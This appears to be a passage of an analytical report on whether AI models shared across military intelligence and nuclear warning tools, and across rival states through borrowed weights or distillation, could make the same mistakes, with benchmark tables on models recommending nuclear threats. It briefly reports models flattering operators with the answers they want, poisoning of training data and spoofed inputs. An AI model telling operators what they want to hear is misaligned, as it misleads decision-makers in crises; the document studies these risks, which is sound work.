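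Replacing the call with a second AI model would bring back the shared errors. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

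## Shared models inside one state's warning, intelligence and command tools

A government could wrongly conclude that a rival is about to attack because several of its AI tools made the same mistake. For that to happen, four premises must all hold:

1. Tools at several stages, from intelligence to command, run on a few models.
2. Officials treat the tools' outputs as separate evidence.
3. The models err together on the cases that matter.
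4. No check outside the models catches the error in time.

Public statements by American officials establish that the Pentagon uses a few models for much of its intelligence and planning work, but not that any of these models support missile warning. Models often err together in tests, but those tests used exams and forecasts. It is mostly conjecture whether officials would double-count the models' outputs in a crisis, and whether every outside check would then fail.

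### The Pentagon's suppliers

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, only Anthropic's Claude models were working in classified systems at the time. They reached those systems through Palantir, a software company whose Maven system helps the armed forces analyse intelligence and select targets. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later called this a mistake, saying the department had been "solely reliant on one model". The first premise was therefore once almost literally true for language models on classified networks.

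The arrangement broke down over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label usually applied to foreign firms. A federal judge struck down the blacklisting on 27 August (Weinger 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). But on 25 September an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule, which lets the department keep removing Claude (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Two weeks before that ruling, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had already moved to other models, including everything on Maven.

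The replacements come from agreements that the Pentagon announced on 1 May. It first named seven firms: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Oracle joined a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The agreements cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified work. Some firms were still settling the details, and nobody said when the models would be available.

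The eight firms may supply fewer than eight separately trained models. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies, and such companies often host models that others have trained. A tool from OpenAI and a tool that runs on Microsoft's servers could therefore have the same weights. The exclusion of Anthropic was also incomplete. In May the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was reportedly still using the company's Mythos model.

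Most of the Pentagon's AI users work on a separate platform, GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reported an official's estimate that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. When the second Trump administration began, only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gave a higher user count than Harper a day later, so one of the two counts was probably out of date or measured something different.

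GenAI.mil handles only unclassified data, some of it sensitive, so missile-warning data presumably does not pass through it. But the official who gave Harper's figures said the department would extend the most advanced models to its secret and top-secret networks, and to special access programmes, which are even more restricted.

None of this means that a language model is used in missile warning. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026 that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The publicly known nuclear uses are not closely related to warning. Scharre and Depp mention cybersecurity for NC3, and TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* describes a plan to combine Minuteman III maintenance data from 60 disconnected systems.

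Thirty specialists discussed the same question at a workshop in February 2025. According to *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025), it was unclear whether the United States was considering generative AI for its nuclear forces in addition to the rule-based AI it already used. The first premise therefore holds for intelligence and planning. There is no public information on how much of the material reaching a warning centre has passed through a language model.

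### Diversity of supply and diversity of error

Michael said the May agreements were meant to give the Pentagon "diversity of supply". According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, the department also wanted to avoid vendor lock, which is dependence on a supplier that would cost too much to leave.

Diversity of supply lets a buyer switch vendors if one goes bankrupt, falls behind or refuses a contract. The Pentagon had good reason to want this, since it was still moving work off Claude more than six months after the dispute began. Diversity of error means that when one model misreads an event, another reads it correctly. A buyer with many vendors can still lack this, because their models can all misread the same event.

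An office with several vendors may still rely on one model for each mission. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, so different models suited different missions. Matching each mission to its best model should improve the answers, but it doesn't check one model's answers against another's. That requires someone to put the same question to two models and read both answers.

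Offices that are free to choose their own models may not stay on different ones for long. If three offices each chose among three models at random, all three would pick the same one a ninth of the time. If each office instead has an 80% chance of picking the current favourite and otherwise picks one of the other two at random, all three will match about half the time. Michael remarked that the leading model changes every month, perhaps every week. Offices that always switched to the leading model would still all be using the same one.

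Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that users who can compare several models' responses will learn that the models work differently. Comparing responses should help users notice mistakes when the models disagree, but it cannot expose a mistake that all of them make. It might even make a shared mistake more convincing, because people who have often seen the models disagree will give more weight to their agreement.

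### How an intelligence tool can shape a nuclear judgment

American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing forces. Shanahan explains in the magazine *Arms Control Today* that monitoring includes assessing information on "worldwide events of interest". Ordinary intelligence, including any that AI tools help to produce, therefore feeds into nuclear decisions by design.

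Shanahan's examples are tools that few people would think of as nuclear, such as Maven's image-recognition models and the language models that staff use to define a problem or analyse a mission. An error could pass from one tool to the next. Suppose an image model mistakes fuel lorries at a base for missile carriers. An analyst asks a language model to summarise the week's activity there, and the summary mentions missile carriers but leaves out the image model's uncertainty. A regional assessment repeats the summary, and officers updating nuclear options read the assessment. Anyone along the way could have stopped the error, but each person saw only the previous product.

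So far this is a cascade, but it becomes a common-mode failure when someone checks the assessment with a second tool that runs on the model that wrote the summary. If an officer asks that tool whether the base's recent activity fits preparations for an attack, the same bias may produce the same answer from different documents.

Shanahan warns that a real crisis may leave no time to ask whether AI has shaped an assessment. He wants agencies to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Without that disclosure, even an official who understood the problem could not tell which reports to discount. An AI error could plausibly affect nuclear decisions this way, but he gives no case in which one has.

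### Counting one model as several sources

Research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, offers some support for the second premise. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop noted a considerable literature on it, including cases in which people followed a machine's instructions despite obvious reasons not to. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, add that people verify less when a tool combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation, and more readily accept outputs that match their expectations.

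But automation bias, which leads people to give one tool too much weight, is a different mistake from double-counting, which occurs when they give substantial extra weight to a second and third tool that share the first one's model. An official who distrusts AI could still double-count. If the official in the earlier example of the fabricated report had let each AI product only double the odds, counting three products from one model separately would still have raised the estimated chance from 10% to 47%, instead of the 18% that results from counting them once.

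Office rules could make the mistake harder to avoid. One American official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. The official wanted people to learn the tools, which is reasonable, and GenAI.mil does not handle classified warning. But if intelligence offices adopted the same rule, reports by five analysts could all contain one model's phrasing and judgements while appearing to the reader to be the work of five people.

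Other evidence suggests that officials would be careful. In 1980, the command posts checked their displays against sensor data. Some workshop participants expected older leaders to be wary of AI, while others said that leaders are often more accepting of it than their subordinates. No published experiment appears to have tested whether warning officers discount agreement between tools after learning that the tools share a model. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run, but until someone runs one, the second premise is supported only by analogy.

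### The cases that matter

Models from different developers often miss the same exam questions. The third premise is narrower because it requires them to misread the same ambiguous military event and, to cause a false warning, to err towards seeing a threat.

This is plausible because relevant data is lacking. No records of a nuclear missile attack exist, and military data from other wars may not make up for that, because no two wars are alike. For example, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes data from Iraq and Afghanistan, where American forces fought insurgents, as a poor guide to today's conflicts.

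Further training could also introduce shared flaws. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a tool that developers reward for decisions that fit existing doctrine, and that then performs badly against an adversary whose tactics don't fit that doctrine. Contractors who applied similar rewards to different models might give them the same weakness. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that a tool may give its operators the answers they want. During a scare, two officers who feared an attack could reveal that fear in their questions, and each could get an answer that confirmed it.

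An adversary might cause the shared error on purpose, by corrupting a model's training data or feeding the model spoofed sensor readings. A single attack could then deceive several offices that share the model. Developers and outside researchers have seen such weaknesses in experiments with advanced models, but that is not evidence that anyone has exploited these weaknesses in a warning system.

The direction of the error is also uncertain. AI Frontiers reports a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. If tools that draft options had the same tendency, several of them might recommend escalation together. But the study does not establish that models would overestimate a threat, because choosing a move in a simulation is a different task from identifying what is on a lorry. Spiro's finding that three older models overestimated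 the likelihood of geopolitical events is more relevant, though those models were forecasting public events.

### Sensors, leaders and other checks

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that a shared model would bring a state close to launching, because radar and infrared sensors do not run on language models. If every AI tool in Washington mistook an exercise for the start of a war, the satellites would still detect no exhaust plumes and the radars would detect no warheads, as in the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980.

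Leaders provide a further safeguard. AI Frontiers argues that no government will let AI decide on nuclear use, for several reasons:

- An AI system would have to resist an enemy's attempts to manipulate its inputs, which developers have found very difficult to achieve.
- American law calls for a human in the loop, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch.
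- Political leaders have too much confidence in their own judgement to hand over the most important decision of their lives. In China, that authority belongs solely to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party.
- Armed forces have little need for AI in this role. It helps them find moving targets, but nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance.

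The war with Iran in 2026 fits this account. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks and used AI to help track and sort them. Nobody has linked that use of AI to a nuclear decision.

This is persuasive as an argument against delegation. AI Frontiers also argues that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. But a shared error could mislead them without blind obedience, because it would affect the briefings from which they form that judgement, and they might have no contrary view. Rosen and Anderson-Samways make a similar point about targeting, where a person formally authorises a strike after software has framed the choice. Much of this is probably consistent with the AI Frontiers essay, which also warns that AI-driven misperception makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war.

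Sensors measure heat and motion, but someone still has to decide what the measurements mean. That decision depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. With the hypothetical satellite in the earlier calculation, one false alarm raises the estimated chance of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to just under 1%. Suppose that several intelligence tools share an error and have already persuaded officials that the chance is 1 in 100. The same false alarm then raises it to 90%. The mistaken intelligence has nearly the same effect as a second alarm, even though the satellite's error was independent of the tools' error and no language model processed the satellite's data.

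Radar could still correct the mistake. If the radars would detect 99.9% of attacks of the expected kind, their failure to detect one would bring the chance back down to about 1%. If they would detect only 90%, the chance would remain close to one half. Radars should detect a large ballistic missile attack much more reliably than that, so they are a strong check on warnings of such an attack. But on Blair's timeline, the president may have as little as two minutes left to decide by the time the radars report.

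The sensors cannot detect an intention to attack or tell whether a missile in flight carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so they offer no check on errors about either. A state acting on strategic warning may disperse its bombers or raise its alert level before radar can detect anything. A shared error is therefore much more likely to lead to a mistaken alert than directly to a mistaken launch.

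The separation between sensors and intelligence could also shrink. Peck's *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit is looking for software that would merge the two. According to InternetUA's *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the story, the software would assign a confidence level to its alerts and issue them within five seconds of receiving new data, ideally within two. It would also pass its results to automated command systems.

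This project is for air and missile defence, so it is not evidence about nuclear warning. It is also unclear whether the software would include a language model, although it would need some way to read the intelligence reports. If a nuclear warning centre adopted the same design, an officer who saw an alert marked "high confidence" might not know how much of that confidence came from the radar and how much from intelligence reports. An officer who had already read those reports would count them twice.

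AI could also strengthen the outside checks. Agahi suggests using it to compare a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, and to spot unusual readings that indicate a faulty sensor. A small program that did only this, using only measurements, would have little in common with a language model that reads diplomatic reports. Its errors would probably be different, which would make it a useful check on the intelligence tools.

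Existing rules do little to protect these checks. The law on keeping a human in the loop concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover software that analyses intelligence or ranks options. In 2025 the workshop participants knew of no American guidance for judging where NC3 should use AI. They also observed that much of the system is too old to run modern AI. For now, its age is a barrier to using language models in warning, but it was not designed as a safeguard, and modernisation will remove it.

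Human review can also fail. On 28 February 2026 a strike in the war with Iran hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without adequately verifying the intelligence behind them. The case is relevant only to whether people catch bad intelligence in time, because it involved conventional weapons and does not show two models making the same mistake.

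The argument needs every premise to hold, but multiplying the premises' separate probabilities would understate the risk. The safeguards around a shared model can themselves have a common cause of failure. In a severe crisis, officials are rushed, the events are unfamiliar and the rival may be practising deception, which makes each failure more likely. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose officials double-count in 10% of alarming events, the models err together in 10%, and outside checks fail in 10%. If these failures were unrelated, all three would happen in 1 event in 1,000. Now suppose a tenth of the events are crises in which each failure has a 55% chance, and the chance is 5% in all other events. Each failure still occurs in 10% of events overall, but all three coincide in about 1 event in 60.

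### Other nuclear states

Much less is public about other countries. All of the five major nuclear powers except Russia have made political statements that humans should control nuclear decisions. Britain, France and the United States did so in a joint 2022 paper, and China did so in its 2024 agreement with the United States. The workshop participants found no shared understanding of what the commitment requires in practice, and the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still called in November for agreements to turn that commitment into operational safeguards.

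The best evidence on China is a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from its armed forces. According to AI Frontiers, none concerned nuclear decisions. This supports the view that China is not delegating launch authority to AI, although a secret nuclear project might not appear in a published request. The study is weaker evidence about intelligence and planning, where Chinese forces are also adopting AI. Shanahan says the line between nuclear and conventional systems is even less clear in some other nuclear states than in the United States, so an error in an intelligence tool there would have more ways to affect a nuclear decision.

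Smaller nuclear powers might be more exposed than the United States. A government with only one approved model would automatically meet the first premise, and one with few satellites and radars would have less evidence to contradict a mistaken assessment. None of these states has published which models its warning and intelligence staff use, so whether any of them is in that position is conjecture.

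## How similar the models available to rival states are

Rival governments rarely buy AI from the same supplier. For both to misread an event in the same way, their models would have to acquire similar errors through borrowed weights, distillation, or common training text or methods. The United States and China are the best-documented case, but most of the evidence concerns commercial models, and very little is public about which models either country uses for nuclear warning.

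### Borrowed weights

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model from the American company Meta. According to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2024), two of the researchers' three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces. The researchers wanted ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and to support operational decisions.

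The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* reports that the model was fine-tuned on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta said that military use broke its terms of service, but it has little control over a model that anyone can download.

ChatBIT, which was built on Llama 2, is good evidence that Chinese military researchers were willing to use American weights. It is poor evidence that Chinese forces rely on them, because Llama 2 is now several generations old and the researchers did not reveal whether ChatBIT had entered service, according to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. If an American contractor had adapted Llama 2 for an intelligence office, the two tools would probably have made similar errors about events that neither side's extra training covered.

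Stanford HAI, a university institute, also describes Chinese open-weight models as spreading around the world. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has gained users in the United States. The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements were all with American firms, so a Chinese model is more likely to influence an American assessment through a subcontractor or an outside analyst than through an official platform.

Smaller rivals might be more likely to use the same model weights than the two countries with the strongest developers. An Indian and a Pakistani contractor could both download and adapt the same open-weight model without either knowing that the other had. It is not publicly known whether anyone has done this for a warning tool.

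### The distillation dispute

A developer can distil a rival's model using only that model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, which CyberScoop reports involved 28.8 million interactions in six weeks.

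In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the broadest accusation. In a joint advisory, they named six Chinese firms and argued that distillation was "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the firms build models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that four of the six (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI) allegedly drew on both Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. If so, the four firms' models could resemble one another as well as the American originals.

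None of the six firms answered requests for comment on the advisory. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". According to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), an article in Chinese state media, the commerce ministry called the charges groundless and threatened countermeasures. The ministry also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use.

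The most specific reply had come in July, after White House officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that his company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) also reports outside experts' objections that the officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

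Xian's reply reasonably answers the claim about Fable 5, but it does not address the agencies' later allegation that Moonshot had been collecting answers from Claude and GPT since mid-2025. It also does not address a further accusation from OpenAI, which Ruberry (2026) reported on 30 September in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses and other metadata, but it has not published all of this evidence. It also competes with the firms it accuses, and it argues that distillation is a reason to keep export controls. The Chinese firms and their government have equally obvious reasons to deny the charge.

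Distillation can lead models to share errors regardless of whether it is theft or who copied whom. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations over K3 but argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) quotes the ministry's stronger claim that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models". If both governments are right about the other side's companies, the two countries' models have been trained on each other's outputs.

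How much error this passes on is much less clear. The number of exchanges is not a measure of how much a model learned, and most of the alleged copying had little to do with judging foreign governments. MiniMax, which accounted for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic alleges, targeted coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges, about 1% of the total, are more relevant. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind answers and grade other answers against a set of criteria. A model trained to get high grades from Claude could plausibly learn to produce the kinds of arguments Claude rates as convincing, including mistaken ones.

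Tang and colleagues' experiments suggest that hidden traits would rarely pass between unrelated models, but errors visible in the teacher model's answers should pass more easily.

American countermeasures might make the models less alike. The Next Web reports that the three agencies suggested secretly making subtle changes to the answers that suspected distillers receive. A Chinese model could then learn errors that the American model it was distilled from does not make. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had already argued in April that developers who rely on distillation should have little confidence in their models' "integrity and reliability", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If China later used such a model in its warning system, the countermeasure would have made a shared error less likely but a Chinese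 error more likely. That would do more harm than good if the Chinese error were a false alarm.

### Common text and common methods

The evidence for the other two channels is indirect. Developers in both countries can collect the same public web pages, books and scientific papers. Spiro suggested that overlapping text explains correlated forecasting errors, but this concerned three American developers. It supports the general mechanism but does not measure how far it extends to China.

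The evidence that training methods make models more alike is a little stronger. In a small side test by Goel and colleagues, models from developers in Abu Dhabi, the United States and France made more similar errors after instruction training. The test included no Chinese models.

Developers in different countries also measure progress on many of the same public benchmarks. Land found signs that one model had learned the errors in a benchmark's answer key. If two developers train for the same test, their models could learn the same errors even if the developers exchange nothing, though an error on a physics question would not necessarily matter to a warning centre.

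### What keeps the models apart

Classified data is probably the strongest reason that rival states' AI tools would reach different conclusions. An American tool and a Chinese one would work from different intercepts, agents' reports and satellite pictures, so they might disagree about an event even if they had the same weights. This effect is weaker for material that both can see, such as a leader's speech or a forged report on a public website.

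*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. So a tool working in Chinese and one working in English may err differently even if both derive from the same model.

Chinese rules on political content make Chinese models differ from American ones on some subjects, but the effect may be narrow. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. If that is true, an American model helped produce the training that makes a Chinese model different. Such training could distort a model's assessment of what Chinese leaders intend, but it has no obvious bearing on its ability to tell whether a column of lorries is carrying missiles.

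Each country's armed forces can also train models on their own doctrine, as the ChatBIT researchers did. This should make identical errors less common, but it could increase mirrored errors, in which each side's model wrongly identifies the other side's actions as threats. If an American model is trained on examples of Chinese deception, and a Chinese model on examples of American surprise attacks, both may classify a harmless exercise by the other side as a threat.

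People have gotten around bans on foreign models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, yet it describes a single network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Bans probably keep Chinese command staffs from relying on a model that runs on an American company's servers, which rules out a shared outage or bad update. They do much less to stop a Chinese developer from training its own model on an American model's answers.

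### Eight models on nuclear questions

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark is the most direct comparison of American and Chinese models on nuclear matters. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, produced it with the company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios in which a model has to advise a government. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis or war. The other 75 are split equally among arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons.

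The scenarios leave the countries blank, and Jensen and colleagues filled in different states. In the escalation scenarios, they sometimes added sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike. This produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models, four American and four Chinese, shuffling the order of the options, and collected 380,560 responses.

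In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The table gives the share of answers in which the model chose either nuclear option, and the share of prompts for which all five runs gave the same answer.

| Model | Developer's country | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Either | Same answer five times |
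|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | China | 21.9% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 19.6% | 0.8% | 20.3% | 25% |
| Qwen3 | China | 14.6% | 0.9% | 15.5% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 15.1% | Under 0.01% | 15.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 11.3% | 1.9% | 13.2% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 9.9% | 0% | 9.9% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 9.0% | 0.7% | 9.7% | 36% |
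| ERNIE 4.5 | China | 7.7% | 0.7% | 8.3% | 49% |

The models have different tendencies, especially on escalation, where 27 of the 28 pairs differed by more than chance would explain. Fewer pairs differed this way on arms control (10) and on stopping another state's programme (5). None did on building weapons, which almost every answer advised against.

The models' behavior did not divide by country. The three with the highest nuclear rates are Chinese, but so is the one with the lowest. The Chinese models average about 17% and the American ones 12%, but randomly splitting the eight models into two groups of four would produce a gap at least that large 23% of the time (in 16 of the 70 possible splits). In arms control, GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate most often, while ERNIE and GPT agreed most often, so each pair had one Chinese and one American model.

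Models that gave similar answers on one subject could also differ on another. DeepSeek and GLM gave the most similar answers on escalation but were far apart on arms control. A government that chose two models because they disagreed about one kind of question could not assume they would disagree about another.

Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The exception was Claude, which chose them most often when advising Pakistan. The similarities between the models extend well beyond North Korea. The next table shows the average published rates for the American and Chinese models separately.

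| State receiving the advice | Four American models | Four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 26% | 37% |
| Pakistan | 17% | 23% |
| France | 14% | 19% |
| Russia | 13% | 20% |
| United Kingdom | 12% | 16% |
| China | 10% | 15% |
| India | 10% | 13% |
| Israel | 9% | 13% |
| United States | 8% | 11% |

The two groups rank the nine states in the same order, except that France and Russia swap places, as do India and Israel. The Chinese models were more willing to recommend nuclear options overall, but they reserved them for much the same countries and, on average, recommended them least to the United States.

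This looks like the influence of shared public text, though the benchmark cannot prove it. In a side test, a quarter of the answers to prompts that cast China as the decision-maker mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which models from either country could have learned from the same articles. Jensen and colleagues caution against calling the pattern a bias, because states have different policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so advising it to make such a threat may fit its doctrine.

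The prompts were about what a state should do, whereas a warning tool is used to judge what a state is doing. Nobody has established that the same associations affect both tasks. If they do, an American and a Chinese tool might each exaggerate the danger in an ambiguous North Korean missile movement.

Two models with different overall rates of recommending nuclear threats may still tend to err in the same situations. Suppose one model recommends a threat in 10 of 100 scenarios and another in 20. If their choices were unrelated, they would both recommend a threat in about 2 scenarios, but the same rates would also allow them to do so in as many as 10. Jensen and colleagues have released the scenarios and responses, so other researchers could count how often an American and a Chinese model recommend a threat in the same scenario. That count would not show whether either recommendation was a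 mistake, because the scenarios have no right answers and no expert answers for comparison.

The models were also inconsistent across runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This randomness makes two tools less likely to give the same bad advice on a particular day. Researchers should therefore compare how often an American and a Chinese model agree with how often each model agrees with itself, which may be far below 100%.

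Prompt wording shifted some American and Chinese models in the same direction. Adding sentences about national survival and a strategic nuclear strike raised the nuclear rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, and did not significantly lower it for any model. Frightened staffs in rival states who wrote similarly leading prompts could therefore get a similar shift from different models.

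The test format limits how far these results apply to real tools. A nuclear planning staff would not normally put a single multiple-choice question to a general-purpose chatbot. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject all the listed options in a small sample, the models did so in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of the others, usually to combine options or attach conditions. All the prompts were in English, which may have made the Chinese models seem more like the American ones than they would be in actual use. Developers have also since replaced several of these models.

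### A test that could find a shared blind spot

To find a shared blind spot, testers need cases whose true explanation they know. Former intelligence officers could create these by first deciding whether an imaginary rival is holding a military exercise, bluffing or preparing to attack, and then writing the reports that each situation would generate, including gaps and attempts at deception. Testers would ask each model for the correct explanation and a confidence level, but not for a recommended action. They could also use obscure episodes from declassified archives if they were sure that no model had been trained on them.

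Testers would give each case to American and Chinese models several times in both English and Chinese, so that chance variation did not hide a consistent error. They would also swap the countries in each case. A model is biased about countries if it calls the same troop movements an exercise when the troops are American and attack preparations when they are Chinese. If American and Chinese models each judged the other country's forces to be more threatening, their errors would mirror each other, and testers who looked only for identical answers would miss them.

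The testers would score harmless and hostile cases separately, and they would need many of each. If two models each raise a false alarm on 10% of harmless events and their errors are independent, both will raise one on about 5 events out of 500. Finding 20 such events would be strong evidence that the errors are connected. With only 50 harmless events, the same rates would produce two shared false alarms instead of an expected half, a difference that could easily be luck.

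Models from both countries might still make the same errors because some cases are hard for everyone. Kohli's study of sentence judgements suggests testing this by having people judge the same material. Analysts from both countries, or at least people who read both languages, would study each file. If most of them correctly recognised an exercise and models from both countries called it an attack, the models would share a blind spot that human review could catch. If the analysts were also wrong, the file might be misleading, or the people and the models might share an assumption.

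The United States could run much of this test more easily than China. All four Chinese models in the benchmark are open-weight, so American researchers could download them, test them on a closed network and tune them on published Chinese military writing. Of the four American models, only Llama is open-weight. To test the others, Chinese researchers would have to send their cases to servers that American companies control, revealing which situations worried them.

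Neither government could test the other's secret tools. At most, each could measure how often the public models make the same errors before either side adds its own files and doctrine. If those models misread the same exercises in the same way, each government would have a reason to check whether its own adapted version still did so.

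## What a shared blind spot could do in a crisis between rivals

If American and Chinese AI tools did share a blind spot, both governments could misread the same event at about the same time. This could also happen without AI, since two governments might hold the same mistaken assumption or make unrelated mistakes on the same day. Similar models would make such coincidences more common.

Ordinary mutual misperception is slower and needs no common cause. Each government misjudges the other's intentions, often over years. For example, each may see its own new missiles as defensive and its rival's as a threat. The two governments are then wrong about different things.

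Automated systems that react to each other can escalate a crisis even if each reads the other's moves correctly. If each state's software always set readiness one level above its rival's, one routine move would send both to the highest level. Slowing the software down would interrupt this escalation, but it would not correct a false belief that both governments held from the start.

### Events that both sides could misread

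Many of the usual causes of false alarms can mislead only a government's rival, because the government knows its own actions. Global Zero's *Nuclear False Alarms* describes how a Russian exercise set off a missile alarm at Ramstein, an air base in Germany. Staff cancelled the alarm once it was clear that the launches were part of a planned exercise.

Both sides can misread an event in the same way only if neither of them caused it, as with a launch by a third state. In January 1995 a large weather rocket launched off Norway looked on Russian radars like the start of an American nuclear attack. President Boris Yeltsin reported that it prompted him to activate Russia's mobile nuclear command system, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States could not share this error because it knew it was not attacking. But suppose a third state's submarine fired a test missile from waters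 where American and Chinese submarines also patrol. Radar would show where the missile was going, but not who had fired it or why, and both governments might use intelligence tools to find out. If the suspects included North Korea, the tools might be biased toward the same answer, since American and Chinese models in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark associated countries with nuclear options in similar ways.

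The unexplained loss of a satellite is especially awkward because it removes a source of evidence and can also count as evidence of an attack. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, in *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”*, describe how American warning procedures would change in a severe crisis with Russia. A positive indication from one sensor system would be enough for a high-confidence assessment, and losing a sensor to presumed hostile action would count as a positive indication. A solar storm that disabled both countries' satellites could therefore look like an attack to each of them, even if neither used AI. A RAND analysis assumes that both countries follow similar procedures, so it puts American and Russian false alarms in a single fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a failure.

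A forged recording could also mislead both sides if it concerned a third country. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that his country was a nuclear power too, according to the Modern War Institute's *Artificial intelligence autonomy and the risk of catalytic nuclear war*. Only Pakistan was fooled, because Israel knew it had made no such threat. But a fake recording of a North Korean general ordering a launch might fool both Washington and Beijing.

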